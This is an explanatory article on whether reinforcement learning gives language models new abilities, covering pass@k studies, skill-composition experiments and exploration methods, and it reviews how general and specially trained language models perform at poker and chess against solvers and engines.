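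The smallest model also practised tic-tac-toe. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, its average score against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a perfect player it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing. It needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play this well.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests on frontier models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The bandit task also tests exploration within one episode, which a poker player needs to learn about an unfamiliar opponent. Exploration during training can happen without the model planning it, because random sampling makes the model bluff in one attempt and check in the next. Sampling stops producing this variety when the model gives one action nearly all the probability.

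### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Many of them measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is also the chance that a training group of k attempts contains at least one success.

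A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the original model would almost certainly solve both problems given 256 attempts, while the trained model would never solve B.

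Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

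With that many attempts, a model may guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the RL-trained model wrote. They concluded that RL had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every k.

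*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts, and its answers were right 23.5% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, short training mostly taught the model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy on a lenient measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that long training can also improve reasoning.

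In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but used the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the benefit of RL. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of it by itself. The mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

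A small change of this kind might be enough in poker, where a good player can differ from a bad one by a single word, "bet" or "check", at a few points in each hand.

### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that the pass@k results are misleading because the base models could already solve most of the test problems, which left little for the models to learn through RL. They therefore invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, so that no model could have learned the functions in pretraining.

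One function removes repeated letters and another puts marks around each letter. For "aab", removing repeats first gives «a»«b», while adding the marks first gives «a»«a»«b». To answer correctly, a model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the functions one at a time by imitation. It was then trained by reinforcement learning to predict the result of applying two functions in a row, with each answer scored only as right or wrong. On combinations of three functions it had not practised combining, its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies close to zero. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers to two-function problems also helped very little.

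This is good evidence that RL can extend a skill to harder problems, but the model still had a lot to learn. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and combined them perfectly, it would get 73% of the three-function problems right.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a model can start combining skills without examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required combining them, and scored near zero when a problem required a new kind of solution. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had practised the separate steps of a calculation, but RL on chains of three to five parts helped only if the model had first imitated some two-part examples.

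Researchers agree more that practising skills in combination works better than practising each one separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second used the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

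In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the number puzzle Countdown. RL alone taught models to solve puzzles with more numbers, and with arrangements of operations they had not practised. The models remained weak at some of the more lopsided arrangements.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the strongest evidence for new strategies in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small network on artificial rules for replacing strings of letters, so they knew everything in its training data. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took more text than the length limit allowed, so the network needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

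Before RL, the network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it reliably solved them within 16. Shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by round 12,500 the network used them more often than the original rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked each shortcut against the rules and found that most were valid. The experiment gave a similar result when repeated with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits.

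Imitating successful attempts improved results faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off. Successful attempts can contain useless or invalid steps, which imitation also copies. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so it makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

The network could make progress because 60% of its training problems were at the easiest level, where it sometimes succeeded. It learned shortcuts on those problems and used them on harder ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers argued that a model trained with prolonged RL can solve problems that the base model fails to solve even after very many attempts.

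### The importance of a first success

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested when this kind of learning starts. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451 (a 9 becomes a 2). Each problem combined two to four operations.

Qu trained three small models until they could perform each of two operations almost perfectly, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of the operations combined. All the copies then received the same RL. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy before and after RL.

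| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

In the first row, no model solved any test problem in 64 attempts before RL, yet Gemma improved and the others didn't. Qu then checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes seem to have been enough to start the learning.

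This explains much of the disagreement. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so it had some successes to build on. The models in *Select and Improve* may have had too few successes until they saw examples. RL mainly makes a base model more reliable at tasks it often solves, as Yue and colleagues found, but it can also turn occasional successes into a skill and then extend that skill. These are small models on artificial tasks, but the zero-signal calculation predicts the same pattern.

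This picture only partly applies to poker, because a hand has no correct answer. A terrible bluff sometimes wins, so nearly any player would have a high pass@256. A poker model will seldom lack scores to learn from, but it may not attempt an unusual line of play, such as a bluff over three rounds. It also has to learn how often to make each choice, and more exploration doesn't solve that problem. Too little exploration may not be why self-play made the small model worse at Leduc hold'em.

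### Ways to make useful attempts more common

Training the model to imitate examples before RL is the most direct remedy. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL without earlier supervised training left accuracy below 3% on problems that combined four string functions. Supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40% on one set of problems and 48% on another, and RL then raised it to about 50% and 61%. RL alone failed even with twice as much training text. For poker, a solver could supply examples of rare but sound bluffs, and RL could then adjust how often the model makes them.

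A curriculum chooses problems to suit the model's current ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. They picked ten problems that a model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to those 20. They then trained the model with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated the process three times.

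The new training raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 350 problems in total, so they must have lost 38 that they could solve before. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL gave higher pass@1 than the new training on two of the three tests. The teacher's solutions introduced new ideas, so the gain can't show what RL would have found alone.

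Graded rewards help by distinguishing a poor attempt from a hopeless one. Chess makes this easy because an engine can evaluate every legal move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, used the engine Stockfish to score a move by its expected result:

score = P(win) + ½ P(draw).

A move with a 40% chance of winning and a 50% chance of drawing would score 0.65. A move with a 45% chance of winning and a 10% chance of drawing would score only 0.50, although it wins more often. Training with this score worked better than training with the chance of winning alone or with the move's rank among the legal moves.

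Even a detailed score can't help if the model makes the same move in every attempt. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by what they call verbalised action masking:

1. The prompt lists the moves that the model may choose, and any other answer earns a penalty.
2. The model makes eight attempts.
3. If none of them is the move that Stockfish rates highest, the program removes the moves already tried from the list.
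4. The model makes eight more attempts with the shorter list, for up to four rounds in all.
5. GRPO compares the attempts within each round and updates the model.

Suppose a model chooses among four moves with probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and the last is the best. Eight ordinary attempts have a 0.8% chance of including it. If the program removes the first two moves and the model chooses between the other two in the same proportion, the best move's probability rises to 10%, and eight attempts have a 57% chance of including it. A real model might respond differently to the shorter list, but it would be penalized if it kept repeating its most likely move.

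The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. With the same number of attempts, masking produced higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO for both models. The 3-billion-weight model trained with masking also scored higher than the 7-billion-weight model trained with ordinary GRPO. An earlier project had reported that this kind of chess training plateaus, so better exploration seems to have allowed some further progress.

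The models trained with masking also made smaller mistakes in complete games against a weak setting of Stockfish. For this test, they had been trained on positions from games against the engine. Training on the fixed collection gave better results on puzzles but worse results in complete games.

Masking requires a list of possible actions and a reliable score for each. A poker environment could list fold, call and several bet sizes, and a solver could estimate their values. But the procedure stops when it finds the best move, and in poker several actions may be equally good if the player mixes them correctly. Masking could make the model try a bluff but still fail to teach it to bluff 40% of the time. A bonus for unusual actions would have a similar limitation. The developer would have to remove the bonus before training ends, or the model would keep making bad bets that earn it.

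### Searching with thousands of agents

Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This is strong evidence against the general form of Clark's complaint, because agents built on general models can find a solution to a famous open problem. However, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is unclear how much of the strategy the agents found for themselves.

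A search for a proof also needs only one success, as long as a computer can check the proof. If each attempt had one chance in 100,000, a million independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Real agents can do better than this by building on partial results. A poker player, however, has to choose one action, and no program can tell whether it was the right one just from who won the hand. A poker model therefore has to play well on average, and finding the right play once in 100,000 attempts is not enough.

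Training for reliability can make a model less useful when it gets many attempts at each problem. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues that replaced 4% of the tokens, the mixed system was nearly as accurate as the trained model with one attempt, but it solved more problems with 256 attempts because its answers were more varied.

Searching for a solution doesn't change a model's weights, either. A developer would have to train the model on what the agents found, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the moves its search selects. The agents could instead put what they find into a poker-playing program before the game starts.

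## What happened when language models were trained and equipped for poker

GTO Wizard, the company behind the strongest purpose-built player described earlier, also measured how well language models play with no poker training. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt listed the model's cards, the betting so far and the legal actions, and the model replied with an action and a sentence or two of explanation. The model had no calculator, code interpreter or random number generator, so it had less help than Tostino proposed.

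The match against GPT-5.4 shows why the researchers corrected the results for luck. GPT-5.4 actually won 29 bb/100, or about 1,450 big blinds in all. The correction, called AIVAT, replaces the one hand that GTO Wizard AI held with an average over all the hands it could have held, which reduces GPT-5.4's winnings to 5.52 bb/100. It then subtracts 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for lucky choices by GTO Wizard AI, which often acts at random:

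5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84.

GPT-5.4 won more chips but was the weaker player. AIVAT, a method that corrects poker results for luck, cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as roughly 50,000 uncorrected ones.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
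| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 |
| A program that acts at random | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released less than three years later, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The standard errors for the top three models are 3 to 4.4 bb/100, so their order could be due to chance.

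Reasoning before acting cut GPT-5.4's losses from 57.5 to 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands. But GPT-5.3 did about as well at its second-highest reasoning setting (−18.2) as at its highest, which cost 3.6 times as much.

Clark's low opinion of language models at poker was fair in October 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were current. It was less fair by March 2026, when the best general models were losing to GTO Wizard AI no faster than Slumbot, a purpose-built former champion that lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The general models might still lose to Slumbot, because how fast a player loses depends on the opponent. In May, Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at −13.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

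GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* is supposed to give live rankings, but in June 2026 it still showed "Coming soon" in place of scores. Nobody appears to have published a score against GTO Wizard AI for a model released since then, including GPT-6 Astra. Models have improved quickly at most other things in that time, so the −13.2 score is probably out of date.

### Misread cards and predictable play

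GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating cards of different suits as if they matched. For example, it reasoned about a suited queen-nine when it held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades. GPT-4 made stranger mistakes, such as concluding that both players held five fives when there were three fives among the shared cards.

Provost and colleagues think misread hands explain only part of the gap, and a rough calculation supports this. For every 100 hands, GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds and misread about two hands. If the misreadings caused the whole loss, each would have to cost eight big blinds on average. Matching suits add only a few percentage points of equity before the shared cards appear, so most of these mistakes should cost far less. The model would therefore still lose even if it read every card correctly.

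The models' other weakness was that they rarely mixed their actions. When GTO Wizard AI raised first, GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else it played. An opponent who noticed could fold to every reraise unless they had a strong hand.

GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed approximation of equilibrium and never adjusts to its opponent. Provost and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of mistake. A player makes a value mistake by choosing an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A player makes a frequency mistake by choosing a reasonable action too often or too rarely, which loses money only if an opponent exploits it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock makes only frequency mistakes.

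The benchmark measures only value mistakes, so the 16 bb/100 that GPT-5.3 lost is a lower bound on its exploitability, subject to sampling error. Its true exploitability could be several times higher.

The instructions may also have discouraged mixing. The only goal given in the prompt was to maximise expected value against a solver that approximates equilibrium. Against an exact equilibrium strategy, a player gains nothing by mixing. A better test would use an opponent that adapts, and would include this fact in the prompt.

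### Contests between models

Other contests rank models against one another. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) describes one in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 came first, and Gemini 3 Flash came third at about a tenth of the cost. Models with very different styles did well, but the clearest losers, such as Llama 4 Maverick, played too many hands and rarely bet.

Each game lasted only 100 hands, and the same model's final chip count varied widely when only the cards changed. Vals AI reduced this noise by repeating deals and moving the models between seats. But the ratings only compare the models with each other, so they don't measure how far even the winner is from good play.

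In one published hand, a model lost track of its chips and still won. It held two aces, started with 209 chips and called a raise to 120, which left it with 89. In its explanation, it put the remainder at 149. On the next round it announced a bet of 150 and calculated that this would leave 59. It won 467 chips, and Vals AI praises the hand as the most profitable way any model played those aces. The aces were strong enough that the error didn't matter, but in a closer decision it could make the model underestimate the risk of a bad call.

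Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced another poker benchmark and tournament for general models early in 2026. Google said it aimed to test whether models can infer opponents' hands and adapt to their styles, which the match against GTO Wizard AI doesn't reward.

### Imitating good players

Training on expert decisions has brought the gains that bluecalm expected and run into the limits that michalsustr predicted.

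*PokerBench*, a 2025 paper by Richard Zhuang and colleagues, supplies solved poker decisions for training and testing language models. Without training on these examples, all the models they tried, including GPT-4 and several Llama and Gemma models, fell short of optimal play. Training produced marked improvements, and models with higher test scores also won more in games. But a match between the trained model and GPT-4 exposed limits of simple imitation, and Zhuang and colleagues concluded that models need more advanced training. Provost and colleagues add that the 11,000 test situations are handpicked, so they leave out much of what happens in a real game.

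Maugin gives a clearer example of imitation failing in an unfamiliar situation. He had been a professional player of Spin & Go, a fast three-player tournament in which each player starts with 25 big blinds. He trained SpinGPT, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, on 320,000 of his own decisions. Training took ten hours on one graphics processor. On hands it hadn't seen, SpinGPT chose his exact action and bet size 80% of the time. About 1.4% of its choices were illegal, such as a raise when nobody had bet.

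Maugin then tested SpinGPT against Slumbot, which plays with stacks of 200 big blinds. SpinGPT lost heavily because it kept going all in, which is often correct with 25 big blinds or fewer and disastrous with 200. Its training data contained no stacks that deep. The model had learned when its teacher went all in, but not how that decision depends on the amount at risk.

A hand-written rule fixed the worst of this by replacing each all-in bet with a bet of two thirds of the pot or a raise to three times the opponent's bet. With the rule, SpinGPT won 13.4 bb/100 against Slumbot over 30,000 hands (95% interval 0.5 to 26.3). This suggests the patched model was at least as good as Slumbot, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

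Maugin's comparison table also lists PokerGPT, an earlier language model trained on low-stakes hands, as winning 15.8 ± 4.9 bb/100 over 10,000 hands against Slumbot. That margin of error looks too narrow because, judging by SpinGPT's results, luck alone should give about ±22 over that many hands. Maugin warns that the papers may calculate their margins of error differently, so ranking the two models would be unwise.

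In a further stage, SpinGPT trained on 270,000 solver-generated hands and 50,000 of the human ones. Maugin calls this offline reinforcement learning, although the model didn't play any hands. Training made the solver's choice more probable relative to other actions. The resulting model beat the imitation-only version by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100 over 10,000 hands, with stacks of 25 big blinds. Adding the solver's examples therefore improved on imitating a professional alone, at least in a match between the two versions.

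But those examples can't teach mixing, because Maugin labelled only the action with the highest expected value as correct for each hand. When betting and checking are equally good, the label depends on a negligible difference, and the model learns to choose the same action every time. SpinGPT also sometimes treated 5.11 as larger than 5.2, an error that one line of code could prevent.

### Learning from practice in small games

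Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em to test whether practice improves on imitation. Leduc uses six cards, two in each of three ranks. Each player gets one card and bets, then a shared card appears and they bet again.

For the imitation stage, a program based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) supplied about 5,000 decisions, and GPT-5-mini wrote reasoning for them. The researchers then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning.

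In one experiment, the model practised by self-play without tools and received a score only at the end of each hand. This setup is the part of Tostino's proposal that needs no poker expert.

In the other, the CFR program scored every action. Let r(a) be the program's accumulated regret for action a. The reward is

R(a) = (r(a) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the legal actions. Suppose the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −3, 0 and 6. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.7, so the rewards are about −1.1, −0.3 and +1.3. This is the same arithmetic as in Group Relative Policy Optimization, but it compares the actions available in one situation instead of several attempts at it. The model therefore learns which decision was good without waiting for luck to average out.

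The table gives the chips won or lost over 100 games, averaged over opponents that included other game-playing programs and untrained language models.

| Training | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Leduc, against the CFR program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.8 | −47.9 | −68.5 |
| Regret rewards alone | +4.1 | −23.6 | −55.0 |
| Imitation, then self-play scored on the result | +10.7 | −72.6 | −103.5 |
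| Imitation, then regret rewards | +17.1 | −9.8 | −34.0 |

(The averages for the trained models include games against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which couldn't be its own opponent. Leaving those games out lowers the trained averages by no more than eight chips and keeps the same order.)

Every kind of training helped in Kuhn poker. In Leduc, regret rewards after imitation recovered most of the losses, whereas self-play added to them. The model trained on regret rewards alone halved its average loss in Leduc and won 2.5 chips against GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports that regret rewards without imitation brought no improvement in Leduc, citing a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini that the paper's table lists for the self-play model.

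The Leduc column isn't enough to judge Tostino's idea. The comparison has no row for imitation alone, so the damage may have come from the imitation and not from the self-play. The two kinds of practice also used different opponents, since the model that received regret rewards practised against a player who acted at random. A sample of 100 games is also small. If a typical Leduc game swings by four chips, luck alone moves a 100-game total by about 40. The 63-chip gap between the bottom two rows is probably real, because each average covers eight opponents, but many of the smaller differences may not be.

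The choice of model may matter more than the training. In Leduc, the best-trained 7-billion-weight model lost 34 chips to the CFR program. Without this training, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost 25, and GPT-4o and o4-mini lost 8 each. These samples are just as small, but they are a good reason not to assume that a strong model would respond to self-play as the 7-billion-weight model did.

The regret reward also has a weakness. When there are two legal actions, the formula always gives one +1 and the other −1, whether their regrets differ by 100 or by 0.01. A model that maximises this reward will always take the action with the higher regret, even in a situation where equilibrium play mixes the two. Rewarding every decision can therefore remove value mistakes without fixing frequency mistakes.

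Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini grade the models' explanations from 0 to 2. In Leduc, the untrained model scored 0.95 for reasoning from poker principles and the self-play model scored 1.89, but the self-play model lost more chips than any other model. Factual accuracy hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.88. Imitation had taught the model to sound like a professional. This is a good reason to judge poker models by their results rather than their explanations.

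### Giving the model a solver

Dai and colleagues then built ToolPoker, in which the same 7-billion-weight model can query a solver. A single request returns the recommended action, the hand's equity and the likely ranges. The model again imitated about 5,000 examples, this time with solver requests added, and then practised on situations from a collection of 400,000. It received +1 for choosing the solver's action and −1 for any other, plus smaller rewards for correct formatting and successful requests.

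| Opponent | Leduc: regret-trained model | Leduc: ToolPoker | Limit hold'em: regret-trained model | Limit hold'em: ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | −37.0 | +11.5 | −77.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | −64.5 | +18.0 | −82.5 | +63.0 |
| DMC | −43.5 | +1.0 | −80.5 | +61.5 |
| CFR program | −34.0 | −3.0 | −70.2 | −5.0 |

NFSP, DQN and DMC are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Limit hold'em is the full card game with fixed bet sizes. ToolPoker beat all three networks in both games and nearly broke even against the CFR programs. Over 100 games, a loss of 3 or 5 chips is indistinguishable from zero.

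A player that copies a solver's moves should break even. A few lines of ordinary code could pass on the solver's recommendation without misreading it, but ToolPoker sometimes described the situation wrongly in its request, or received the right action and then chose another. Btilly's objection applies fully to ToolPoker.

More surprisingly, a version trained without the reward for matching the solver lost 54.5 chips to the CFR program in Leduc, not much better than the untrained model's 68.5. It still had the solver and earned rewards for using it successfully. So a model can call a tool correctly without basing its play on the result. A developer who adds a calculator to a poker environment needs to check that the model's bets depend on the calculator's output.

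The solver made the model's explanations accurate enough that ToolPoker could plausibly serve as a tutor. Their score for factual accuracy in Leduc rose to 1.95, because the model could quote equities and ranges that it had been unable to work out itself.

### Expert rules for a strong model

Li and colleagues gave strong models PokerSkill, a system of expert-written rules that sorts each hand into one of 23 classes and recognises about 60 betting patterns. Before each decision, it adds the relevant advice to the prompt and lists a few permitted actions.

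The central device is a budget for how much betting a hand can support. Suppose one of the player's cards pairs the highest shared card and the other is weak. In an ordinary pot, this hand starts with an attack budget of 2.1, or 1.6 if the shared cards contain a pair. Two bets that use up 0.6 and 0.8 would reduce the 1.6 to 0.2. A player who acts second on the last round must normally check a hand like this once the budget is 0.5 or less. The budget links decisions that a model would otherwise make separately, so it crudely addresses michalsustr's worry about consistency.

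The results below are in bb/100 against GTO Wizard AI. Each comes from at least 5,000 hands, adjusted for luck. (The paper's results table calls the margins one standard error, while an appendix says that all its intervals are 95%. The comparisons here use the more cautious reading.)

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
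| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The improvement is clear for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 is too noisy to rule out chance.

The rules with no language model did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 on its own. GPT-5.5 with the rules beat the rules alone by 7.5 bb/100 (standard error 2.8), which is unlikely to be luck. For the two Claude models, the advantage was about 5 bb/100, which could be luck.

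However, the rules-only player is a weak comparison. It always takes the first permitted action listed and can't use the written advice that the language model sees. A simple program that chose among the permitted actions more sensibly might close part of the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the expert system's contribution from the model's judgement.

Some decisions left the model almost no choice. In one published hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs, and the first three shared cards were a seven, a six and a jack. The only viable option under the rules was to bet 4.5 big blinds, a quarter of the 18-big-blind pot, and GPT-5.5 bet 5. Before the shared cards appear, a table of hands and frequencies guides the model's choice.

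PokerSkill also combines accurate card reading, restricted actions and expert strategy. Tostino's view depends mostly on what accurate card reading and a calculator can do. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that describes the situation accurately but leaves out the strategy. Recovering most of the improvement with that version would have been strong evidence for simple tools, while recovering little would have meant that the improvement came mainly from the experts' knowledge.

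The remaining mistakes resemble the ones people raised in the Hacker News thread. The models still choose poor bet sizes, as Clark expected, and fail to plan across rounds. In the paper's example, a model makes two bets that are each within its budget, then faces a raise on the last round without enough budget left to continue.

The paper's results do not establish its title's claim that language models can play expert-level poker. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 bb/100 to a near-equilibrium program, and without scores for professionals against the same program, we can't tell whether an expert would do better or worse. GPT-5.5 also cost about 30 cents a hand, or around $1,500 for 5,000 hands.

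### The experiment that is still missing

Clark and Tostino were arguing about an experiment in which a strong language model is trained by reinforcement learning on no-limit hold'em and allowed only a calculator, code and a random generator. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by early December 2026. The table shows how close the existing work comes.

| Experiment | Model | Game | Poker training | Help during play |
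|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provost and colleagues | Strong | No-limit hold'em | None | None |
| Maugin | 8 billion weights | No-limit hold'em | Imitation and solver examples | A rule against going all in, in the Slumbot match |
| Dai and colleagues, self-play | 7 billion weights | Kuhn and Leduc | Imitation, then practice | None |
| Dai and colleagues, ToolPoker | 7 billion weights | Leduc and limit hold'em | Imitation, then practice | A solver |
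| Li and colleagues | Strong | No-limit hold'em | None | Expert rules |

Kumar and colleagues ran a contest in which the models wrote poker bots, but the models' own weights didn't change, so the contest doesn't fill the gap either.

A bot running on GPT-6 Astra, with Python for its calculations, repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* (September 2026). Balatro is a single-player game in which the player scores points by making poker hands. It rewards calculation and planning, but there is no opponent to bluff and no range to estimate, so it leaves out the part of poker that tools help with least.

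Measuring the result of the missing experiment would be fairly cheap. GPT-5.3's score has a standard error of 3 bb/100 after 5,000 hands, so detecting an improvement of 5 bb/100 at two standard errors would take about 15,000 hands before training and another 15,000 afterwards. Each set would cost about $3,000 at GPT-5.3's price. Training an opponent to exploit the model, as suggested earlier, would add to the cost.

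The training would cost far more, and few people outside the leading laboratories can train a model of that strength. Those laboratories also have little commercial reason to spend the money on poker when a solver already plays it better. The lack of a published result is therefore weak evidence that the method fails, but it also means that supporters of simple tools have no success to cite.

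## What happened in chess and other games

Chess lacks most of the features that make poker hard to learn from a score. Both players see the whole board, so neither has to estimate the other's range. Neither needs to play randomly, because every position has at least one move that is as good as any random mixture of moves. The result doesn't depend on luck, and a chess engine such as Stockfish can grade every legal move. Imprecise play does more harm in chess than in poker, but the internet has huge numbers of chess games recorded as text, and some models have learned a lot from them.

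### From copying games to reasoning about them

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text, and users soon found that it could play chess. Slatton (2023) put it at around 1,800 Elo, after it beat Stockfish's level 4 (about 1,700) and lost to level 5 (about 2,000). On the Elo scale only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

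1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the model the moves so far, under a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and took its continuation as the next move. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. It was still predicting text, not trying to win. When White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model brought its own king out too. It also solved only about half as many puzzles when Carlini reached the same positions through an implausible series of moves.

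The skill probably came from the training text. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1,800 or higher. Yet GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves. Slatton blamed the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. If that's right, a model can have chess knowledge in its weights that it doesn't use when it answers as an assistant.

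General models now play better than this while reasoning in words. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. In October, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated ratings of 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They report that the median grandmaster is rated 2,730 for fast games on the chess site Lichess. By the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5 points in 100 games against a grandmaster with that rating.

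Ratings from different sources aren't comparable, so subtracting 1,800 from 2,201 doesn't give the gain since 2023. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 on another leaderboard, 332 points below its 2,201 rating. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may also be stronger than either of the two that Bhaskar and colleagues name.

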